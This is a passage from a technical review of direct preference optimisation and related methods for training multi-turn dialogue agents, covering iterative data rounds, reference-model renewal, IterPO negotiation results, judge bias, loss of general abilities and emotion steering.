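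The study's main alternative was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts and favours those that score above the group's average. Adding imitation of demonstrations to GRPO made it more robust in some settings. Neither task involves dialogue, but a good counselling agent could also have the problem with rejected examples. If both of its sampled replies are suitable, the choice of which to label as rejected may be nearly random.

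*ARPO* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. With the same tasks and the same number of attempts, GRPO scored 26.0% and DPO trained on stored attempts scored 22.4%. DPO used only one good and one bad attempt per task, so part of the gap may come from the attempts it didn't use.

### Sampling, labelling and training in rounds

Developers can keep DPO and renew its data instead. One round works as follows:

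1. The current agent talks with users or a user simulator.
2. At selected points in these conversations, it writes two or more responses to the same history.
3. A person, a judge model or a measured outcome determines which response is better.
4. DPO trains the agent on the new pairs.
5. The trained agent starts the next round, with either the original reference model or a new one.

Step 1 addresses the history mismatch and step 2 the response mismatch. Preference Tree Optimization used rounds of this kind for counselling. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports that M-DPO's rounds, which improved a maths model on MATH, also raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, from 77.5% to 83.9%. In both cases the gains came from several changes at once, so they do not measure the effect of new histories alone.

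*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for renewing the data. In its analysis, a training step makes a response more probable if that response wins more often in the data than the policy's implicit rewards predict. A response that never appears in the data provides no signal. In a real model, training still changes the probabilities of such responses because parameters are shared, but nothing ensures that these changes are improvements.

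One experiment trained an eight-billion-parameter model in two rounds. The first round replaced the chosen responses in a public dataset with the reference model's own samples that a reward model scored highest. The second continued training on the best samples from the improved model.

| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| First round against DPO on the original data | 52.7% |
| Second round against first round | 52.1% |
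| Second round against DPO on the original data | 58.6% |

The direction is encouraging, but the figures are not very consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, win rates of 52.7% and 52.1% would combine to about 55%. The reported result is three or four points higher. That difference may be noise, and it is larger than the gain from either round alone. The experiment also tested only single replies, so it provides no evidence about conversation histories.

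Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can remain worse than RLHF, even with new pairs throughout training, when the policy is too limited to represent the best behaviour. When the policy and the reward model share the same limitations, however, DPO with new samples can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO.

### Should each round have a new reference model?

If the original reference model stays in place, $\beta$ limits the total change over all rounds. If the latest agent becomes the reference model, each round starts with a fresh allowance. With the same reward throughout, the best policy after $n$ rounds is then

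$$\pi_n(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{n\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $n$. The toy agent, with a reward of 1 for the question and a $\beta$ of 0.5, would change as follows.

| Round | Asks the question, original reference model | Asks the question, new reference model each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 65% | 93% |
| 3 | 65% | 99% |

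Renewing the reference model helps if the original one is far from the desired behaviour, but it also removes the fixed reference that keeps replies varied. Kim and colleagues calculate the effect exactly in a simplified model, where a reply is a number and its reward falls with the square of its distance from an ideal value. If $\beta$ and the initial variance are both 1, the agent's average error and the variance of its replies both fall to a third of their starting values after one round, a fifth after two and an eleventh after five. Losing variety is ideal when there is only one right answer, but there can be many good replies to a client.

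*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that such loops can also be unstable. When the trained policy supplies both the next samples and the next reference model, some settings make the policy oscillate indefinitely, while others make its variety collapse. The paper identifies settings that guarantee stability and extends the analysis to DPO. A developer who updates the reference model should therefore track both the variety and the quality of the agent's replies from round to round.

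### Iterative Policy Optimization

Real users are rarely available during training, and simulated ones may be unrealistic. IterPO, the method in *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025), needs neither inside the training loop. Developers release the agent, record a batch of its conversations, train it on them and release the new version. The paper first appeared in November 2025 as *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*.

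IterPO reduces learning over several turns to repeated learning on single turns. A model learns from the recorded conversations to predict $Q^\pi(x,y)$, the expected final result if the agent gives response $y$ to history $x$ and then continues with its current policy $\pi$. GRPO then trains the agent on single responses, with this prediction as the reward. This training doesn't require playing out the rest of the conversation, because the prediction already accounts for it.

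Jiang and colleagues prove that this can improve whole conversations. Suppose that at every history, the new policy's responses have an average $Q^\pi$ at least as high as the old policy's. Then using the new policy for the first response and the old one afterwards cannot lower the expected result. Using the new policy for the second response as well cannot lower it either, and so on to the end of the conversation.

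The condition "at every history" is hard to meet because the prediction comes from the old agent's conversations and may be wrong at points that only the new agent reaches. Releasing the new agent and recording its conversations provides data on those points, but too many training steps between releases would bring the drift back.

The team tested IterPO on six negotiation games between two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, only one of which was trained. Each of four rounds used 400 conversations. The scores below are averages over three runs on new scenarios. Better deals score higher, but the score falls by 10% for every additional turn. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) is a relative of DPO that learns from single examples marked good or bad, here according to whether the conversation ended in a deal.

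| Game | Before training | KTO | GRPO on each turn alone | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item (Craigslist) | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money (Ultimatum) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing objects (Deal or No Deal) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies (CaSiNo) | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

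IterPO had the highest score in five of the six games, though its lead in the Craigslist game was negligible. Its lead was clearest in Deal or No Deal and the alliance game. Part of the improvement came from shorter conversations, but the deals also improved in all six games. In most games, the agent learned to ask about the other side's priorities and propose a complete deal sooner.

The comparison did not include DPO, so it does not show that IterPO would beat DPO trained on new pairs in every round. A developer could also use the predicted results to label DPO pairs, which Jiang and colleagues did not try. No simulator ran during training, but a fixed language model played the users in the recorded conversations. Real users vary more, and their behaviour may change between releases.

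IterPO also depends on what the first agent does. If the agent almost never reaches a deal, the recorded conversations contain little to learn from. If it nearly always gives the same reply, the prediction is unreliable for any other reply. Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting the agent to vary its tone or length while collecting data, but the conversations then come from a different policy and need a statistical correction.

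### What the rounds cost, and what they do to the judge's errors

REFUEL completes two conversations for each training example, and every round of new pairs needs new labels. *InterMT* (2025) lists the cost and complexity of collecting good multi-turn preferences among the main obstacles to this kind of training. With real users, each batch can take days or weeks to collect, and the users have to talk to an unfinished agent. In counselling, the result that matters, such as whether the client drinks less, may not be known for months.

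Using the same judge to label every round is a greater danger. Suppose it overrates replies that open with "Okay" by 0.1 points, and $\beta$ is also 0.1. One round of training to the optimum multiplies the odds of that opening by 2.7. If each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, five rounds multiply the odds by 148. New conversations do not correct the error, because the judge repeats it each time. Keeping the original reference model would hold the factor at 2.7, but it would also limit useful changes.

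In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, a higher reward did not mean a better agent. On recorded questions from the reasoning dataset, REBEL trained on old histories had the highest score from the reward model, 0.93 against REFUEL's 0.87, but it won only 70.4% of GPT-4-judged comparisons with the original model, against 79.6% for REFUEL. This version of REBEL had also moved further from its starting point, as in other cases of over-optimisation.

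Retraining the judge on the agent's latest conversations may help, although a similar step did not fix Baldo and colleagues' counselling agent. Jiang and colleagues kept the best agent from any round instead of the last one, and identified it by the deals it actually reached, a measure that did not depend on the learned prediction. Choosing between rounds of a counselling agent would need a similarly independent check, such as ratings from clinicians who did not help label the pairs.

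## Which general abilities are lost?

Training that improves an agent's counselling can weaken its general abilities, meaning the useful things it could already do outside the target behaviour. These include skills the preference pairs don't cover, such as arithmetic, following a set format or answering in another language. Researchers call this loss the "alignment tax" (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025). Measured changes after DPO range from small gains to a fall of 30 percentage points on one task.

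### Measuring the loss

The usual method is to run the same benchmarks before and after training. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define the loss as

$$F = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta), \qquad C(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi)$$

where $c_k(\pi)$ is the score on benchmark $k$, and none of the $K$ benchmarks overlaps with the preference data. A positive $F$ means that the model got worse on average.

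An average over a few benchmarks can miss a large change. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model whose knowledge and instruction-following scores each rose by less than 1% after training on legal data, while its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%. The paper therefore uses 28 benchmarks, which also cover default habits, such as reply length, and reliability in following a procedure, such as keeping track of earlier turns. Its percentages are relative to the original score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as 10%.

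The scoring rule can also make a model seem to have lost an ability it still has. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, had a model extract details from company filings. Partway through DPO, its measured accuracy fell to 61.6%, mostly because it had started writing "1" instead of "Item 1". Counting the two as equivalent raised the accuracy to 98.8%.

Word overlap has a similar weakness. In Yu and colleagues' chatbot experiment, the model reproduced 45% of the words in good answers before DPO and 31% after. Yet when they asked which government department Britain's weather service joined in 2011, the trained model named a department, while the original model only described the service.

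### Changes on standard benchmarks

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) gives scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, before and after DPO.

| Benchmark | Ability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 70.4 | 77.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 73.4 | 75.5 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 62.4 | 62.7 |
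| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 30.2 | 27.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 53.7 | 51.5 |

The average rose by 0.8 points, so $F$ is negative even though two scores fell. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing is expected to score 25%. Both GPQA scores are close to that, and the test is small enough that the drop could be due to chance.

Truthfulness instead improved in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which used preference pairs to update a model's factual knowledge. Ordinary DPO raised Qwen3-8B's TruthfulQA score from 41.3 to 43.6 and its average over six benchmarks from 67.3 to 68.2. The paper's own variant of DPO lowered a small Gemma 4 model's average by 2.1 points. *LSC-DPO* also tested its own variant on six benchmarks and found no consistent decline. Scores in school mathematics did not drop for either of two model families.

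Thede and colleagues tested more abilities and larger models. They trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data. DPO lowered scores by about 2.4% on average. In the legal experiments, knowledge hardly changed and reasoning fell by 1.2% in the Llama models, but multilingual performance fell by about 9%. The Llama models also refused unsafe requests 7.1% less often. Tool use fell by 5.3% in the Qwen models, mainly because of failures in multi-turn tasks. Larger models did not consistently lose less.

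There is less evidence about over-refusal caused by DPO, and the Bilibili developers' report of it gives no figures. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, the clearest increase in unnecessary refusals came from supervised fine-tuning, which reduced the Gemma models' willingness to attempt tasks with incomplete instructions by 54.9%.

DPO can also make output less varied, as it did with the Pythia model's dialogue replies. Thede and colleagues measured reply length, which is only loosely related to variety. DPO shortened replies by up to 6.7%, while supervised fine-tuning shortened them by up to 39.3% and made their lengths more uniform.

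### Losses from other stages of training

Developers often apply supervised fine-tuning before DPO, so a comparison between the original and the finished model combines two changes:

$$C(\pi_0) - C(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = \big[C(\pi_0) - C(\pi_{\text{SFT}})\big] + \big[C(\pi_{\text{SFT}}) - C(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model. Only the second bracket measures the effect of DPO.

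Thede and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning and DPO using the same amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by 12.7% on average, and DPO by 2.7%. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, the Llama models scored 13.5% below the original models at following instructions, but a further stage of DPO reduced the gap to 1.7%. Their ability to keep track of a conversation over several turns fell by 16.6% in the supervised stage, and DPO recovered only part of that loss.

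Some details of the set-up may have helped DPO. About 60% of the preference data was general rather than legal or medical, and the reference model was the original model, not the fine-tuned one, so DPO may have moved the fine-tuned models back towards the original. The published settings also include a small supervised term in the DPO loss, so the results may not hold for DPO without it.

Two other teams had similar experiences. In *StatLLaMA* (2026), supervised training on statistics weakened maths and science abilities, and DPO substantially restored them. *Thomson* (2026) dropped its separate supervised stage, which quickly damaged general ability even with general data in the mix, and used DPO with a supervised component instead.

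*Retaining by Doing* links reinforcement learning's smaller losses to its use of on-policy data. On-policy data cannot fully explain Thede and colleagues' result, because their DPO runs used fixed datasets.

A later stage of DPO can also weaken a preference learned in an earlier one. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trained models on two preferences, one after the other. Training for helpfulness after harmlessness reduced the margin on harmlessness pairs by 24%. In the opposite order, the margin on helpfulness pairs fell by 69%. The models still ordered 61% and 55% of the earlier pairs correctly, so the first preference had weakened but not disappeared. A developer who adds safety training to a finished counselling agent should therefore retest its counselling.

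### How narrow data cost one model thirty points

Yuan's experiment shows how uneven the damage can be. Yuan trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to analyse company filings, using 549 preference pairs. In 378 of them, the chosen response was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened version without the figures and dates. In the other 171, both responses called a software tool, but the rejected one named the wrong tool. Yuan used a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds a supervised term for the chosen responses. Each of the eight training runs lasted 180 steps, or about 2.6 passes through the data.

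Yuan then tested three tasks with exact answers. The last column gives the average change in the probability of each token in the correct answer.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three details from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% | −14% |
| Writing a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −65% |
| Assigning a request to one of five categories | 93.8% | 63.6% | −77% |

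The categories had fixed labels, such as "COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE". At the worst point, about a fifth of the model's outputs were invented labels in the same style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". Invented labels became less common later, but the model increasingly chose the wrong fixed label.

Lowering the probability of one good analysis of a filing may do no harm, because there are many others, but a request has only one correct label. If that label starts at 60% and a wrong one at 30%, cutting the correct label's probability by 77% leaves it at 14%, and the model gives the wrong label. Yuan suggests that the fixed structure of a tool call offers some protection because it leaves fewer places for errors. Of the 45 tool-call errors that appeared after training, 35 were in the only free-text field, the company's stock symbol.

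The supervised term kept the chosen responses close to their original probability, so at least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. This is consistent with the squeezing effect, in which the lost probability goes mainly to outputs that were already likely. But Yuan did not run a version without the supervised term and so does not attribute the damage to one part of the loss. Memorisation is an unlikely cause, because the margin was almost the same on held-out pairs as on training pairs. A developer who checked only held-out pairs would therefore have missed the damage.

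The experiment used one small model and synthetic pairs that were easy to tell apart, so a loss of 30 points may be unusual. But dialogue agents face the same kind of risk. A counselling agent might have to produce a fixed code to transfer an urgent conversation to a person, and preference pairs about open questions would do nothing to preserve its ability to do so.

### Steering emotion and personality

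Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared DPO with other ways of making a model express an emotion or personality trait. One of these, vector injection, changes the model's internal activations while it writes:

$$\tilde h = h + c\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden embedding at some layer, $v$ is a direction associated with the emotion, and $c$ sets the strength. One way to find $v$ is to subtract the average embedding of neutral text from that of emotional text. The model's parameters do not change.

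The team asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to describe its feelings, invent a memory and continue ambiguous stories. GPT-4o identified the emotion in each reply and rated the quality of the writing from 1 to 5. Llama also chose its current emotion from a list.

| Method | Replies with target emotion | Correct choice from list | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
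| Prompt without examples | 74.6% | 100% | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Injection at two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Strong injection at every layer | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

DPO had a weaker effect than prompting and harmed coherence more. It also generally underperformed on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and on small Gemma and Qwen models. Injection could produce a stronger emotion than any prompt, but only by making the text barely coherent. It allowed finer control of intensity than prompting, whereas DPO responded unpredictably to further training. Human raters who scored some of the replies ranked the methods in much the same order as GPT-4o did.

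The table does not compare DPO and supervised fine-tuning fairly, because the two used different data. DPO used social media posts labelled by emotion, while supervised fine-tuning used neutral sentences rewritten in an emotional tone. In a supplementary test, the team applied supervised fine-tuning to the social media posts. The target emotion then appeared in 33.7% of the model's replies, with a fluency of 2.0, compared with 49.4% and 3.5 for DPO on the same source. The number of training steps differed, but the choice of data clearly mattered a lot.

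DPO was also sensitive to the learning rate. Raising it fivefold cut the share of replies with the target emotion to 27.2% and fluency to 1.3. These results are good evidence that DPO is easy to misconfigure for this purpose and that a developer should try a prompt first, but they do not show how well DPO would work with better preference pairs.

Models trained with either DPO or supervised fine-tuning did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire about extraversion, but did worse when they had to say what they would do in a situation or write an essay. The questionnaire alone would therefore have overstated how much their behaviour had changed.

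The team also tested for side effects on safety, truthfulness, fairness and privacy. Models steered towards joy corrected fewer false statements in users' questions and complied with more harmful requests. Anger made the models' language more toxic but made them less likely to reveal private information. Joy weakened safety under both injection and prompting, so the emotion itself may be responsible. If so, a cheerful agent trained with DPO could have the same weakness, but the published results on side effects cover prompting, injection and supervised fine-tuning, not DPO.

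These tests covered single replies, which may give prompting an advantage. Banayeeanzade and colleagues cite earlier research in which models became more sensitive to context as conversations went on, so a prompted emotion might not last through a long conversation.

### Stopping early

The same experiments show that early stopping can have drawbacks. The table shows results for a four-billion-parameter Qwen model over the course of DPO. An open model judged these replies and gave lower scores for quality than GPT-4o, so the figures are not comparable with those in the previous table.

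| Training steps | Replies with target emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 11.2% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| 64 | 17.8% | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 128 | 27.5% | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| 256 | 40.3% | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 512 | 49.4% | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Stopping at 32 steps kept the writing as good as the original model's, but the emotion hardly appeared. No stopping point gave both a strong emotion and good writing. In Yuan's experiment, accuracy on the category labels had already fallen 8.6 points after 20 steps, so even stopping very early would not have prevented the loss entirely.

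Stopping training early sometimes has no downside. For example, the DPO model that Pipano and colleagues trained to write summaries performed best after one epoch.

### Small adapters and weight averaging

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted version is

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices and $s$ is a fixed scale. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how much the model can change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank of 8 requires training only about 66,000.

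When Thede and colleagues used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning on legal data, lower ranks preserved more general ability but produced smaller gains on legal tasks. A small adapter does not always prevent losses, however. Yuan trained only 0.034% of the model's parameters, and the model still lost 30 points on the category labels. Pipano and colleagues also used LoRA, but their DPO model still declined in later epochs.

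Weight averaging, also called model merging, takes place after training. In its simplest form, the developer mixes the original weights $\theta_0$ with the trained weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_1$$

Because this needs no further training, a developer can test several values of $\lambda$ and choose the best compromise. Thede and colleagues used a more selective merging method on models from the supervised stage and found the same trade-off as with LoRA. Staying closer to the original weights preserved general abilities but lost some of the gains on legal tasks. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging did not remedy forgetting. Researchers therefore need to test separately how well merging protects a model after DPO.

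### General data and safer pairs

Mixing in general data should help if a narrow dataset causes the loss of general abilities, but the results are inconsistent. Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixtures with general instruction and preference data of the same size. The models then lost slightly more ability in mathematics and reasoning but did better on rephrased questions. Removing only the general part of the legal mixture also had mixed effects. If the total amount of data is fixed, adding general examples means using fewer examples of the target behaviour.

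In Yuan's experiment, too, including a task in the training data did not reliably prevent losses on it. Tool calls lost 3.5 points despite having their own training pairs, while extraction lost almost nothing without any. Extraction involved many of the same companies and sections as the training data, which may have helped.

Kim and colleagues instead looked for the pairs that do the most damage. One warning sign is a large difference in length. Let $n_w$ and $n_l$ be the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, and $a_w$ and $a_l$ the average changes in log-probability per token. The difference that DPO increases can then be written as

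$$\delta^w - \delta^l = \frac{a_w + a_l}{2}\,(n_w - n_l) + (a_w - a_l)\,\frac{n_w + n_l}{2}$$

Suppose the chosen reply has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100. Raising the log-probability of every token in both by 0.1 increases the difference between the replies' total log-probabilities by 10, even though the model has not learned what made the chosen reply better.

The other warning sign is a large gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token under the reference model. If the chosen response already scores much higher, the model can learn little from the pair, but if the rejected response does, reversing the order requires a large change to the model.

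Kim and colleagues divided preference data into four groups by each measure and trained on each group separately. The group with the smallest gaps under the reference model lost an average of 0.08 points of general ability, compared with 0.84 for the group with the largest gaps. Both groups gained the same 3.33 points in preference accuracy. When the data were grouped by difference in length, the group with the smallest differences lost 0.38 points of general ability, and the other three lost between 0.82 and 1.77.

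Their preference accuracy is a form of ranking accuracy, which can rise while the model's own replies get worse. A developer who filters pairs this way should therefore still check the target behaviour in complete conversations.
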